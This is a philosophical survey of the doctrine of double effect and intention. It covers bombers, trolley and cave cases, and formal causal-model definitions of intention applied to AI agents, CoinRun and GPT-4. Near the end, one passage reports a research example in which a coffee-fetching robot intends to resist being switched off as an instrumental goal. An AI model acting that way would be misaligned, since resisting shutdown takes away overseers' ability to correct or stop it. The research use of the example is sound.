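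The critics also doubt the explanation in terms of voluntary service. If terror bombing is wrong because the victims haven't consented, then Strategic Bomber's raid has the same fault, since the children in the school haven't consented either. Quinn can reply that only Terror Bomber makes his victims *serve* him. But Mary agrees to fetch the black box, so we don't force her to serve us, and if treating people as available need not involve force, it is hard to say what it does involve. In *A problem for the doctrine of double effect* (1998), Reibetanz objects that people can do some apparently permissible things for the same reasons that Quinn finds offensive. If those reasons make every action done for them wrong, the doctrine will condemn acts that it was supposed to permit. In *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), Dana Nelkin and Samuel Rickless keep the distinction between direct and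 indirect agency but give a new rationale for it.

Shelly Kagan's example of a soldier and a grenade, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, shows how much else the revised doctrine changes. Traditional defenders say that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to shield his comrades and merely foresees his own death. Kagan points out that if someone else shoved him onto it for the same purpose, we would certainly say that person intended the harm to him as a means. The soldier's body shields his comrades in both cases. If shoving him is direct agency, so is throwing himself, and the heroic soldier's death is no longer classed with side effects. Quinn can still permit the sacrifice, but now on the basis of consent, because the soldier serves voluntarily and violates nobody's rights.

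### McMahan's revision

McMahan offers his proposal as a friendly revision of Quinn's, and starts with Quinn's restriction of the doctrine to acts that violate rights. The doctrine needs some restriction of this kind, because a court that summons you for jury duty involves you in its plans and limits your liberty without doing anything specially wrong. But McMahan thinks this one excuses too many people. Suppose you stand to inherit your rich uncle's fortune. You ask him to go out in a storm and roll up your car windows, hoping that lightning will strike him, though the chance is only one in a million. Lightning strikes and kills him. You would not have violated his rights by making the same request innocently, so under Quinn's doctrine there is no special objection to making it in the hope of killing him.

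In another example, a passer-by finds an accident victim who will die within a day unless he gets first aid in the next five minutes. If she gives it, she has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of catching a fatal disease. McMahan thinks this risk makes it permissible for her to refuse, so the victim has no right to her help. But she doesn't mind the risk, and refuses because the victim carries an organ donor's card and two of her friends need transplants. Her refusal seems especially objectionable, though it violates no right.

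McMahan therefore drops the requirement of a rights violation and puts the link with harm into the definition of direct agency. An agent must intend to affect or involve a person in his plans, and must intend an effect on that person which meets one of three conditions:

- it is itself bad for the person;
- the agent believes that it is bad for the person under some other description; or
- the agent believes that, in the circumstances, it is enough to cause the person significant harm, or a high probability of it.

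The presumption against direct agency is then stronger than the presumption against otherwise comparable indirect agency. Terror Bomber meets the last condition because he intends bombs to land on civilians and believes that this will kill or injure them. A bomber who means to hit a school but hits a hospital also meets it, since the definition concerns what he intends to happen. The definition also covers the murderous nephew, because he intends to expose his uncle to a risk of death, which McMahan counts as bad in itself. It does not cover a nephew who merely wants his car windows closed, because the risk he foresees is so small.

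The jury summons still counts as harmful direct agency. McMahan says it is permissible because certain facts, which he calls *nullifiers*, cancel the usual significance of an intention. Here the nullifier is the person's duty to serve on a jury. Consent and the victim's guilt are also nullifiers.

The defender with the flame-thrower intends to stop her attacker and believes that the flames will kill him, so she acts by direct agency, as Terror Bomber does. Her defense is permissible because her attacker, unlike Terror Bomber's victims, isn't innocent. McMahan gives the same verdict on a second defender, who intends to kill a repeat attacker so that he can't come back. Aquinas's followers, who think private citizens may never intend to kill, have to permit the first defense and forbid the second, though most people would permit both.

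This is the most successful of the revised doctrines, but it gives a new role to what the agent merely believes will happen. For McMahan, certainty counts against an agent only when he intends some effect on the victim, and that effect may be harmless in itself. Consider people in a full lifeboat who keep a swimmer out so that the boat won't sink. They intend that he stay out, and they know that this is enough to drown him. So they act by direct agency, even though they would be glad if another boat picked him up. The law-abiding version of the nephew avoids direct agency only because lightning is rare. If he knew that lightning would strike anyone who went outside, his request would be direct agency too, even though he would still want only closed windows.

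McMahan can say that the moral line belongs here, since in all these cases the agent arranges for something to happen to a person, knowing that it will seriously harm him. This would preserve most of the usual verdicts, but "direct agency" now covers many harms that are side effects by any of the usual tests.

Victor Tadros locates the wrong in *using* people. According to Walen's *Wrongdoing Without Motives* (2012), Tadros's book *The Ends of Harm* defends a "means principle" on which it is wrong, with limited exceptions, to use another person as a means. On his interpretation, you use someone when your plans or intentions give that person the role of a tool. His later article *Wrongful Intentions without Closeness* (2015) addresses the closeness problem with the idea that an intention can be wrongful without being an intention to harm. Terror Bomber's victims are tools in his plan whether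 he needs them dead or only needs them to look dead.

The means principle by itself is harder to apply to the cave case. The explorers have no use for the stuck man, who is an obstacle, and they would have been better off if he had never come. The same is true of the child in a craniotomy. Tadros would need to count removing people as a way of using them, or find a separate principle against removing them. Walen rejects the appeal to the agent's mind altogether, and argues that Tadros is wrong to tie wrongdoing to motivation.

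Bronner and Goldstein also extend the doctrine beyond intended harm in *A Stronger Doctrine of Double Effect*. They describe cases in which an agent doesn't intend a harm but still seems to violate the constraint against intending harm, and they offer a new theory of why intention matters. They think these cases also refute the Simple View, on which people do intentionally only what they intend to do. If they are right, a hidden intention to harm is the wrong explanation of what is objectionable in these cases.

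### Accepting the strict view

Grisez, John Finnis and Joseph Boyle think that people intend only their ends and the parts of their plan that they think are necessary for achieving them. Moschella (2023) sets out their position in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*. On their view, to choose an action is to adopt a proposal, and anything outside the proposal is a side effect, even if it is certain and nothing could separate it from what the agent intends. The soldier who throws himself on the grenade proposes to save his comrades by absorbing the shrapnel with his body, and his death is not part of that proposal. Kagan's example was supposed to undermine the conclusion that the soldier does not intend his death, but on the strict view the person who shoves the soldier need not intend it either.

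These philosophers accept an absolute ban on intentionally damaging what they call basic human goods, which include life, knowledge and friendship. They think such a ban can only cover what people intend, because nobody could avoid ever damaging one of these goods as a side effect. Even someone who misses dinner to write a paper may damage a friendship. Moschella also argues that what we choose shapes our characters in a way that what we merely accept does not. For example, a spy who kills his girlfriend to protect his identity makes himself a killer, however much he regrets it.

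Someone who holds this view has to explain why it seems so wrong to push a large man off a bridge to stop a trolley. Moschella says that the pusher uses the man's body, not his death, to stop the trolley, so the push isn't intentional killing. She thinks it is wrong because it is unfair to force him to stop the trolley. She tests fairness by the Golden Rule, asking whether we would accept the action if we were in the other person's place, or if the people it harmed were our own. For example, a pilot who wants to bomb a minor munitions factory in a crowded city should ask whether he would still do it if a camp full of captured soldiers from his own country were next door.

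This suggests an answer about the cave, which Foot's article describes in two versions. In one, the man's head is outside, and rescuers will free him in time. In the other, his head is inside, and he will drown with everyone else. On the strict view, the explorers need not intend his death in either version. But the explosion is much easier to call unfair if he would otherwise have lived. If he would have drowned anyway, he loses only a little time and the others are saved, so a follower of Grisez could deny that the explosion is wrong. Similarly, in a craniotomy it matters whether the child would die with its mother or could be delivered safely if the doctors let her die. Finnis, Grisez and Boyle accept that a surgeon need not intend the child's death when he crushes its skull, so for them the absolute ban doesn't settle whether he may operate.

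Lawrence Masek defends a similarly strict account in *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* (2018). He argues that actions can be wrong because they corrupt the agent's character, and that we have to take the agent's perspective to determine which effects they intend. This gives the strict view a reason not to count an effect as intended just because it is close to one that is. If the doctrine is about how choices affect the person who makes them, we should apply it to the choices that person actually made.

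The hardest case for the strict view is Terror Bomber. Moschella says that he "really is aiming at the deaths", even if only as a means. Sophie, a prisoner, asks a Nazi guard to kill her instead of her daughter. Moschella says that Sophie's death, by contrast, is a side effect, because Sophie would still have achieved her goal if the guard had spared them both or someone had rescued them. By the same test, Bennett's bomber doesn't intend his victims' deaths either.

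Moschella could answer, as FitzPatrick does, that Terror Bomber adopted killing as his actual method. But the bomber had a better reply, that he makes people look dead by hitting them, and anyone who holds the strict view seems obliged to accept it. She would then have to say that his raid is wrong because it is unfair. That is plausible, and perhaps it is all a critic of terror bombing needs. But an impartial Terror Bomber might sincerely be willing to sacrifice as many of his own side's civilians to end the war. Strategic Bomber would pass the Golden Rule test by being impartial in the same way, so it is hard to see how only one of them could fail it.

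Fairness also needs an explanation in the trolley cases. Neither the man on the side track nor the man on the bridge agrees to be hit, but Moschella thinks we should divert the trolley. She objects to the push because it forces someone to stop the trolley with his body. This sounds much like Quinn's complaint about making people serve our purposes, so defenders of the strict view may need Quinn's distinction as a principle of fairness, even though they reject it as an account of intention.

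The strict view can be combined with severe moral judgments. Moschella discusses two arsonists, each hired to burn down a house with someone in it. Alan is paid for the fire, and the death is a side effect. Bobby is paid only if the victim dies. She thinks that Bobby intends the death and Alan does not, but that both are equally culpable, because a callous disregard for side effects can be as bad as an intention to harm. This keeps the line between means and side effects sharp, but fewer killings then fall under the ban on intending death, and the rest have to be condemned as unfair.

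### Whether intentions bear on permissibility

Thomson thinks the whole discussion is mistaken in looking to the agent's intentions to settle whether an act is permissible. In an example that Holton reports, you are a doctor deciding whether you may give a dying patient a fatal dose of a drug. It seems that you should consider the drug and what it will do, not your own intentions. In *Self-Defense* (1991), Thomson makes the same point about a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory near a children's hospital. It would be very strange to tell him that the answer depends on what he would intend when he dropped the bombs.

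Scanlon explains in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) why intentions can nevertheless seem to matter. As Moschella presents the argument, we use moral principles in two ways. We use them *deliberatively* to work out which considerations make an action permissible, and *critically* to judge whether someone took those considerations into account properly. Suppose I promise to sell you my house, but then sell it to someone else for more money. My greed may show that I decided badly, but the sale is wrong because it breaks my promise. It would be just as wrong if I broke the promise out of absent-minded generosity to the other buyer.

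To judge the bombers, Scanlon proposes a principle about war that does not mention intentions. Soldiers may use deadly force only when they can expect it to bring a military advantage, such as destroying enemy fighters or weapons. They must also keep the expected harm to noncombatants as small as the advantage allows, and in proportion to it. A raid on the plant can satisfy this principle, but a raid on a school to frighten the population can't, however the pilot describes his plan, because frightening people is not the relevant sort of advantage. The closeness problem doesn't arise, because nobody has to decide whether the pilot intends the deaths or only the appearance of death, though we can still judge his character by his intentions.

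Moschella replies that this principle needs a justification. Ending a war quickly is useful, so why may soldiers pursue that end by destroying weapons but not by killing civilians? If the answer is that terror bombing works *through* the deaths of innocent people, then the principle relies on the distinction between means and side effects after all. Scanlon could answer differently, for example by arguing that armies will kill far more people if they may attack civilians whenever they think it would shorten the war. But that argument is about the effects of a rule, and it doesn't obviously help with the explorers in the cave, who are not following a rule that armies could abuse.

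*Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility* (FitzPatrick 2003) offers a different defense, arguing that Thomson and others misunderstand how intention enters the doctrine. FitzPatrick distinguishes types, which are kinds of thing, from tokens, which are particular instances of them. The natural way to apply this is to ask whether a plan of an acceptable type would justify the raid, not which particular intention the pilot has. The pilot can then consider the bombing rather than his own motives. He asks whether the good it would do depends on the deaths, and finds that the loss of the plant is enough to justify it. A colleague who hates Enemy's children is a worse man, but he may permissibly fly the same mission.

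This answers the charge that pilots have to examine their own intentions before takeoff. It doesn't remove the closeness problem, because a possible plan can be described as finely as an actual one. We still have to say whether the best justification for a terror raid depends on people's dying or only on their seeming to die. So even with this reply to Thomson, FitzPatrick still needs the criterion of closeness he later developed.

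Moschella defends the relevance of the agent's actual intention. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless you divert it toward a local politician whose policies you think are harmful. In one version you divert it only to save the five. In the other you also intend her to die so that her policies will end. Moschella thinks the first act is right and the second is wrong. Only the first would let you honestly tell her husband that your political disagreements had nothing to do with it.

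The husband would certainly care about this, but that may show only that he would be right to think worse of you. If you *must not* divert the trolley with the second intention, it seems five people should die because the person at the switch has a bad reason for saving them. Moschella could reply that you should divert it for the good reason alone. McMahan similarly says that the passer-by has alternatives to letting the accident victim die for his organs. She could save him, or leave him because of the risk to herself.

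People can't drop a wish at will, but they may be able to drop a plan. You can stop regarding the politician's death as something to bring about, and resolve to do nothing further to ensure it if she jumps clear. Holton draws on moral resolutions, which people use to guard against lapses, to help understand double effect. A doctor who has resolved never to kill her patients has a reason to check her intentions now and then, to make sure she is choosing the dose to stop the pain. But if the right dose is the same whatever she intends, it is hard to see how the check could change whether she may give it. The check is more useful before the next decision, when the patient is comfortable but still alive and she has to decide whether to give more.

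Thomson and Scanlon can accept all of this. They deny that the distinction between means and side effects determines what people may do, but that is compatible with Bratman's way of drawing the distinction.

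## Formal definitions of intention for artificial agents

Computer scientists took up Bratman's account of intention early on, and from the 1990s some designed software agents with explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. The designer of such an agent has already labeled its intentions. It is harder to say what a system intends when it has learned its behavior from data or rewards and nobody has written down its plans. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition. Shoham and Leyton-Brown's textbook on multi-agent systems calls the search for one "the road to hell", according to *Towards Responsible AI* (2025).

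Duff's test of failure is whether an action would have failed if an effect had not occurred. Some recent definitions instead test whether the agent would still have acted if the effect were going to occur anyway. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who waters her plants. If the plants were certain to grow without her, she would no longer want to water them, so she intends to make them grow.

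### Causal models

To apply this test, we have to make one effect certain and leave the rest of the situation alone. A *causal model* gives this idea an exact meaning. It consists of variables, together with equations for how each variable depends on the others. A model of Strategic Bomber's raid needs four variables, each of which is 1 if something happens and 0 if it doesn't: *B* (he bombs the plant), *P* (the plant is in ruins), *V* (Enemy loses the war) and *D* (the children die). It has three equations:

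- *P* = *B*
- *V* = *P*
- *D* = *B*

Once we choose a value for *B*, we can work out the other variables. We can also set a variable *by hand*, by deleting its equation and writing in a value. This changes the variable's effects but not its causes. Suppose Strategic Bomber stays at home, so that *B* is 0, and we set *P* to 1. The plant is then destroyed although he never bombed it. Enemy loses the war, because *V* still depends on *P*, and the children live, because *D* still depends on *B*.

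### Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, assume that an agent assigns probabilities to its possible circumstances and a numerical utility to every combination of values the variables could take. The agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. It therefore compares whole outcomes, as Bratman thinks Strategic Bomber should.

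In the simplest version of the definition, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted had its action had no effect on that outcome. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that this version fails in two kinds of case. In the first, a doctor removes part of a patient's lung to treat cancer, and the patient dies. The doctor would not have operated if surgery had no effect on whether the patient lived, but he did not intend the patient to die.

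In the second, Louis plants a bomb at a table where his cousin Rufus will have lunch with Sibella. He wants both dead, and each death is worth 50 to him. If the bomb could not hurt Rufus, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. So on the simplest version he intends neither death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore test sets of variables together. An agent who does *a* intends to affect the variables in a set *O* if *O* is all or part of some set *O′* that meets two conditions, where *EU* stands for expected utility:

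1. For some alternative action *a′*, *EU*(*a*) ≤ *EU*(*a′*, with *O′* set to the values it would have under *a*).
2. No smaller part of *O′* meets the first condition.

If we fix only Rufus's death, Louis gets 50 by doing nothing and 100 by planting the bomb, so he still has a reason to plant it. If we fix both deaths, he gets 100 either way and no longer has a reason to plant it. He therefore intends to affect both. If he had wanted only Rufus dead, fixing Rufus's death would have been enough to remove his reason, and the second condition would have excluded Sibella's death from what he intends.

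To handle the doctor example, they add a requirement about values. An agent intends a *particular* value of a variable only if the agent thinks that the action could lead to that value and could not lead to a better one. The doctor intends to affect whether the patient lives, and the value he intends is survival.

### The two bombers in numbers

Suppose each bomber assigns a utility of 10 to victory, −4 to the deaths of the civilians, and −1 to flying the mission. Bombing then has a utility of 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 and staying at home has a utility of 0, so both men bomb. To find out what each man intends, we keep him at home, fix some of the effects as they would have been if he had bombed, and check whether his utility is at least 5.

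To model Terror Bomber, we need a variable *L* for whether his victims look dead, and victory now depends on *L*. We can model either the deaths as causing the appearance of death (*L* = *D*) or the blast as causing the two separately (*L* = *B* and *D* = *B*).

| What we fix while he stays at home | Strategic Bomber | Terror Bomber, if deaths cause the appearance | Terror Bomber, if the blast causes both |
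|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The deaths | −4 | 6 | −4 |
| The ruined plant, or the appearance of death | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both of these | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If Strategic Bomber stays at home and the children die anyway, he gets −4, because their deaths count against him and he gets no victory. If he stays at home and someone else destroys the plant, he gets 10. Fixing both outcomes gives him 6, which is also more than 5, but fixing the plant's destruction alone is enough, so the second condition excludes the deaths. He therefore intends to destroy the plant and does not intend the deaths. The requirement about values changes nothing here, because each variable has only one possible value if he bombs.

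In the first model, Terror Bomber gets 6 if his victims die anyway, since their deaths win the war and he avoids the disutility of the mission. He therefore intends the deaths. In the second model he gets −4, like Strategic Bomber, and doesn't intend them.

If we accept the definition, this is a counterexample to the package-deal argument. Strategic Bomber includes the deaths in his calculation and chooses the whole outcome because it has the highest total, but he doesn't intend all of it.

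How much he minds the deaths also makes no difference, as long as he still bombs. If they lower his utility by *d*, bombing yields 9 − *d*, while staying at home with the deaths held fixed yields −*d*, which is always 9 less. So a pilot who cares nothing for the children does not intend their deaths either. Bratman's appeal to personal policies did not easily explain this.

The result can change if the pilot welcomes the deaths. Suppose Strategic Bomber hates Enemy, and the deaths are worth +2 to him. Bombing now yields 11. If he stays home, he gets 10 with the plant fixed, 2 with the deaths fixed, and 12 with both fixed. Only fixing both removes his reason to fly, so he intends both. If the deaths were worth only 0.5, bombing would yield 9.5, fixing the plant would be enough to keep him home, and he would not intend the deaths. He intends them only if they are worth more to him than the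 cost of the mission, so that he would fly for their sake alone.

That is a reasonable way to separate intended from unintended effects, but Bratman would separate them differently. A pilot may be willing to fly just to kill the children and yet never plan to kill them, because the raid on the plant will kill them anyway. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition depends on the pilot's beliefs and values but not on the plan he has settled on, so it always gives two pilots with the same beliefs and values the same intentions.

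Di Nucci's pilots both believe that either the loss of the plant or the deaths would be enough to win the war. If the deaths happen anyway, each pilot gets 6 by staying at home, so the test implies that each intends the deaths, even if one is targeting the plant and would be relieved to find the school empty. The problem is that the test covers only what he would do if the children were going to die anyway, whereas Bratman also asks what he would do if they were going to live.

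In 2015, Kleiman-Weiner and three colleagues had proposed a definition closer to Bratman's question, which Ashton (2021) sets out in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*. Here we *prevent* an effect, rather than guarantee it, and see whether the best course of action changes. The two forms of the test agree about the standard bombers but not about Di Nucci's. If we prevent the deaths, his pilots still bomb to destroy the plant, and if we prevent the plant's destruction, they still bomb to kill the children. So by this definition they intend victory but neither means of achieving it. Ashton gives a similar example, in which a man with two insurance policies blows up his plane, and either policy would be reason enough.

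### How the choice of variables decides the close cases

The two models of Terror Bomber's raid differ only in whether the appearance of death depends on the deaths (the first model) or directly on the blast (the second). FitzPatrick's first reply, that the bomber kills people to make them look dead, fits the first model, and the bomber's answer, that he makes them look dead by hitting them, fits the second. We have to choose a model before we can use the definition to work out what he intends, and the definition gives no basis for that choice.

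Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner raise the same difficulty about the loop version of the trolley problem. Someone diverts a trolley onto a side track that rejoins the main track, where five people are in its path. The trolley stops before reaching them only because it hits a man on the side track. If one variable represents the hit, another represents the man's death, and both his death and whether the trolley stops depend on the hit, then the person who diverts the trolley intends to hit the man but not to kill him. If we leave out the variable for the hit and make whether the trolley stops depend on the death, the same person intends to kill him.

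They think the second model is appropriate if the agent "cannot even imagine hitting the person without killing him". This resembles Harman's suggestion about people whose thoughts are too coarse for Bennett's distinctions, and has the same drawback. A person who has imagined the man surviving the collision has a more detailed model and therefore a more innocent intention.

Even adding a variable for something trivial can change the result. In another of their examples, a student studies for an exam at a cost of 1. Good grades are worth 10 to her and will get her a job worth another 10. If we fix the grades, the job follows, and she no longer needs to study. If we fix only the job, she still has a reason to study, so she doesn't intend to get the job. But suppose we add a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, and assign the value of the grades to it instead. Fixing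 the accomplishment and the job together now removes her need to study, while fixing either alone does not. She then intends to get the job, although nothing about her has changed.

The modeler also has to choose which alternatives to compare the action with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner call these the *reference set*, and one of their examples shows why it can't always contain every other option. Daniel can fund a program that supports 5 schools and 4 clinics or one that supports 2 schools and 5 clinics. Each school or clinic is worth 1 to him, and either program costs 1. He chooses the first program, which yields 8, and seems to intend to support both schools and clinics. But if the 5 schools were guaranteed, he would switch to the second program, which would then yield 9, so he counts as intending to support only the schools. If we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he counts as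 intending to support both.

They also allow the reference set to include what society regards as the moral choice. Suppose an agent saves George instead of both Tom and Jim, because saving two people would ruin his new shoes. If we compare this only with doing nothing, he intends to save George but not to keep his shoes clean. We find that he also intends to protect his shoes only if we include the moral choice, saving Tom and Jim. That finding seems right, but it depends on a view about what he ought to have done, which is close to the backsolving that Delaney warned against. It would be safer to include every option the agent seriously considered.

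Even this can have a surprising result. Suppose Strategic Bomber could also use a larger bomb, which would make the victory worth 12 but destroy a block of flats as well as the school. The deaths would then subtract 8. The larger bomb yields 12 − 8 − 1 = 3, so he uses the smaller one, which yields 5. Compared with staying at home, he doesn't intend the deaths. But if we fix the deaths at the smaller number, the larger bomb yields 12 − 4 − 1 = 7, which is more than 5, so compared with using that bomb he intends the smaller number of deaths. This is much like what Peet calls a merely contrastive intention, since he intends that few people die *rather than* many. We can avoid saying that he intends any deaths by using one variable for the children in the school and another for the people in the flats. He then intends to spare the people in the flats but doesn't intend to kill the children.

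### When one fact makes up another

Setting variables by hand assumes that each can take any of its values regardless of the others. This is reasonable when one thing causes another, because something could always interrupt the cause, but not when one thing consists in another. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock 2023) gives the example of two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL, and total cholesterol, which it treats as their sum. In a standard causal model, we could set all three at once to values that don't add up.

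*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) gives a similar example, in which a person divides the 24 hours of a day among four activities. Nobody can spend seven hours on each, or spend more time on one without taking it from another. If someone exercises more and works less, it is also unclear whether to call this an intervention on exercise or on work. The 24-hour limit is not a mechanism that we could replace with another.

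Many closeness cases involve relations like these. In Pruss's zoo, the first mammal you see is the zookeeper. Suppose the magnate pays as soon as that mammal is dead, however it dies, and the utilities are the same as in the bomber example, with 10 for the money, −4 for the man's death and −1 for shooting. Shooting then gives you 5. A standard model has separate variables for the death of the mammal and the death of the man, and both depend on the shot. If we fix the man's death and nobody shoots, you get −4, which is worse than shooting, so you don't intend to kill him. But this calculation treats the man as dead and the mammal as alive, although they are the same individual. If we rule that combination out, fixing the man's death also fixes the mammal's, so the magnate pays even if nobody shoots. You then get 6, which is better than shooting, so you do intend to kill the man.

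The same correction doesn't help with Foot's cave explorers if we use Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's form of the test. Suppose that blowing the man to pieces clears the passage, and that being in pieces constitutes his death. To test whether the explorers intend his death, we stipulate that he will die whether or not they use the dynamite. This is possible, since he could die of a heart attack while still stuck in the hole. The passage would still be blocked, so by this test they don't intend his death.

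Preventing the death gives a different result. In a standard model, we can keep the man alive while the dynamite blows him to pieces. The passage is then clear, so the explorers still light the fuse, and they don't intend his death. If we rule out living men in pieces, we can keep him alive only by keeping him whole. The dynamite then doesn't clear the passage, so the explorers have no reason to use it, which means they do intend his death. Strategic Bomber is unaffected, because the plant can be ruined while the children live.

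A test that prevents effects and respects constitutive relations therefore comes close to FitzPatrick's criterion, and has the advantage that we can calculate with it. But we still have to specify which combinations are impossible, and FitzPatrick's critics disagree with him about that. If destroying an area constitutes destroying the people in it, we can't keep them alive in the model while the area is in ruins, and a bomber who wants to destroy the area intends their deaths. If destroying the area only causes their deaths, we can keep them alive in the model, and the bomber doesn't intend their deaths.

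Beckers and colleagues extend causal models to allow such constraints and find that they also need a new kind of intervention, which disconnects a variable from its equation. In the cave example, we have to decide whether the man stays whole because the dynamite fails to go off or because it goes off without hurting him.

Standard models also need a utility for every combination of their variables' values. Ashton asks whether someone who blows up a plane for the insurance should get utility from a payout without an explosion, which the insurer would never make. We can usually guess what a person would think of this, but it is much less clear that a machine has any preference about it.

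Some logicians avoid the problem by letting intentions be more fine-grained than possibilities. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) develops a logic in which an agent can intend one thing without intending another that is equivalent to it, even if the equivalence is necessary or the agent knows of it. The logic is meant to exclude foreseen side effects from what an agent intends, which would protect Strategic Bomber from the package-deal argument. But it also allows the man who shot the zookeeper to say that he intended only the death of a mammal.

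### Definitions based on legal intent

People worried about harm from machines might think it hardly matters whether the harm was a means or a side effect. Criminal law can treat a side effect as intended if the defendant knew it was virtually certain. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton 2021) starts from the law instead of from psychology or ethics. Ashton thinks definitions based on legal precedent are more likely to protect programmers from legal action and less likely to impose developers' own idea of intent on society. Ashton also expects algorithms to do criminal harm more often as a side effect than as an aim, because they pursue a single objective and lack common sense. If so, a definition that ignores side effects would miss most of the harm.

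Under Ashton's definition of *direct intent*, an agent directly intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe or infer the result, foresees that its action can cause the result, and aims at the result. The result need not be likely, since an assassin who takes a very long shot still intends to kill. Ashton also counts the necessary steps to an intended result as directly intended.

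The fourth condition causes trouble because Ashton allows an aim to be *implicit*. The agent need only have had an alternative that it thought less likely to cause the result. Ashton compares this to a jury's reasoning about someone who points a loaded gun at another person's head and fires. But Strategic Bomber could have stayed at home, and he knew this would have made the children less likely to die. By this condition he directly intends their deaths, and a runner directly intends to wear down his sneakers. Read literally, the condition leaves hardly any foreseen side effects for a separate category of *oblique* intent.

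That category is the more useful part of the proposal. In Ashton's version, an agent that does *a* in order to bring about *y* obliquely intends a side effect *x* if either of two probabilities is above a threshold *C*, which stands for near-certainty:

- Pr(*x*, if the agent does *a*) > *C*
- Pr(*x*, given that *y* occurs, if the agent does *a*) > *C*

Ashton applies this to an example from the Law Commission, the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, in which a man puts a bomb on a plane to collect the insurance. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, he doesn't intend to kill the people on board. If the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of going off, the first probability is tiny, but the second is 1, because everyone dies if the explosion he wants occurs. So he obliquely intends their deaths, even though the bomb will probably fail.

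These formulas don't include the agent's utilities, so a court could apply them without knowing exactly what an algorithm was trying to achieve, provided it was something other than the effect in question. They also make the closeness problem irrelevant, because Terror Bomber at least obliquely intends the deaths in both models of his raid. But Strategic Bomber obliquely intends the deaths too, since the formulas express the broad view of intention mathematically. They also count harmless effects as obliquely intended. Ashton finds it "slightly strange" that the man with the bomb obliquely intends not to go shopping that day.

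The choice of variables matters here too. J. C. Smith imagined a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will seriously injure the child, who would otherwise die. Smith thought that someone who acts to avoid a result should not count as obliquely intending it. Ashton's formal version excludes any variable that the agent already intends to affect. The father therefore doesn't obliquely intend the injury if a single variable covers whether the child is dead, injured or unharmed, but he does if survival and injury are separate variables.

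### Ward and colleagues' definition

Ward and colleagues keep Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's idea of guaranteeing an outcome but apply it to *policies*, which are rules for what to do in each situation. In their version, outcomes are guaranteed only in particular circumstances. In one example, a spy sends signals to enemy submarines to lure them into minefields. The spy intends the submarines to go east when the mines are in the east, and west when the mines are in the west. If a signal gets lost and a submarine wanders into the mines by chance, the spy did not intentionally cause this, even though it is what the spy wanted.

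In their definition, an agent following policy *π* intentionally causes some outcomes in a given circumstance if those outcomes belong to a set *Y*, and that circumstance to a set *W*, for which some alternative policy *π′* satisfies

*EU*(*π*) ≤ *EU*(*π′*, with *Y* fixed as under *π* in the circumstances *W*).

Again, the definition requires that no smaller sets be enough. Strictly, each variable in *Y* has its own set of circumstances. The definition gives the same results for the two bombers as before when there is no uncertainty and the choice is between bombing and staying at home.

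The change matters when the best outcome depends on luck. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner require an intended value to be the best one that could result. Ward and colleagues consider a recommender system whose goal is to keep people watching and which can show them addictive videos. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best outcome for the system, though the system can't influence it. Under the older definition, the system intends this outcome and not the ordinary watching for which it chose the videos. Under the new one, it intends only the watching that it causes. Ward and colleagues prove that, under their definition, agents never intentionally cause anything that they don't believe their decisions cause.

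Their examples separate side effects from instrumental goals, which an agent pursues as a means to something else. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car. He would still start the fire if her car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he doesn't intend to destroy it. A robot that fetches coffee has to get the beans, run the machine and stop people from switching it off before it finishes. It could skip any of these steps if the result were guaranteed, so it intends all of them, including resisting being switched off, which nobody gave it as a goal.

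Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal model's diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision through the outcome to its utility. Bob therefore can't intend what happens to Alice's car, because he doesn't care about it. Strategic Bomber does care about the children's deaths, which lower his utility by 4, so this condition doesn't rule them out. When such a path exists, we still have to do the calculation to find out whether the agent intends the outcome.

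### Testing learning systems

The calculation requires knowing what the agent believes and values, but many learning systems have no explicit model of the world to consult. A *model-free* reinforcement-learning agent, for example, learns from rewards which actions to repeat without predicting their effects. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such an agent may still meet Duff's definition of acting with an intention, which requires wanting a result, believing that the action might bring it about, and acting because of that belief. The agent arguably wants whatever earns it rewards, and training makes it more likely to repeat actions that have earned them. The paper concedes that treating this tendency as a belief may be "stretching belief too far".

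Ward and colleagues avoid the question by giving a second definition based only on behavior. We guarantee an outcome and check whether the system changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller intervention would have had this effect, the system intended that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the system responds to every change in its environment by choosing the best available policy, and departs from its alternative only when it gains something. No real system is likely to meet these conditions exactly.

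Ward and colleagues first apply their definition to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs through a level to collect a coin. Researchers trained an agent on levels that always had the coin at the far right end. When they later put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end. Ward and colleagues conclude that this agent had not intended to get the coin. A second agent, trained with the coin in many places, went for the coin wherever it was instead of heading for the end, so they conclude that it did intend to get the coin.

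Placing a coin in front of an agent makes the coin easy to get but doesn't guarantee that the agent gets it, so the experiment only approximates the test. Ward and colleagues also acknowledge that checking every combination of outcomes is impractical. The experiment does establish that getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for the first agent to run to the end.

They then tried the test on the language model GPT-4 by adding a sentence to a prompt. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin, and GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. So by the behavioral definition, GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user to seek help.

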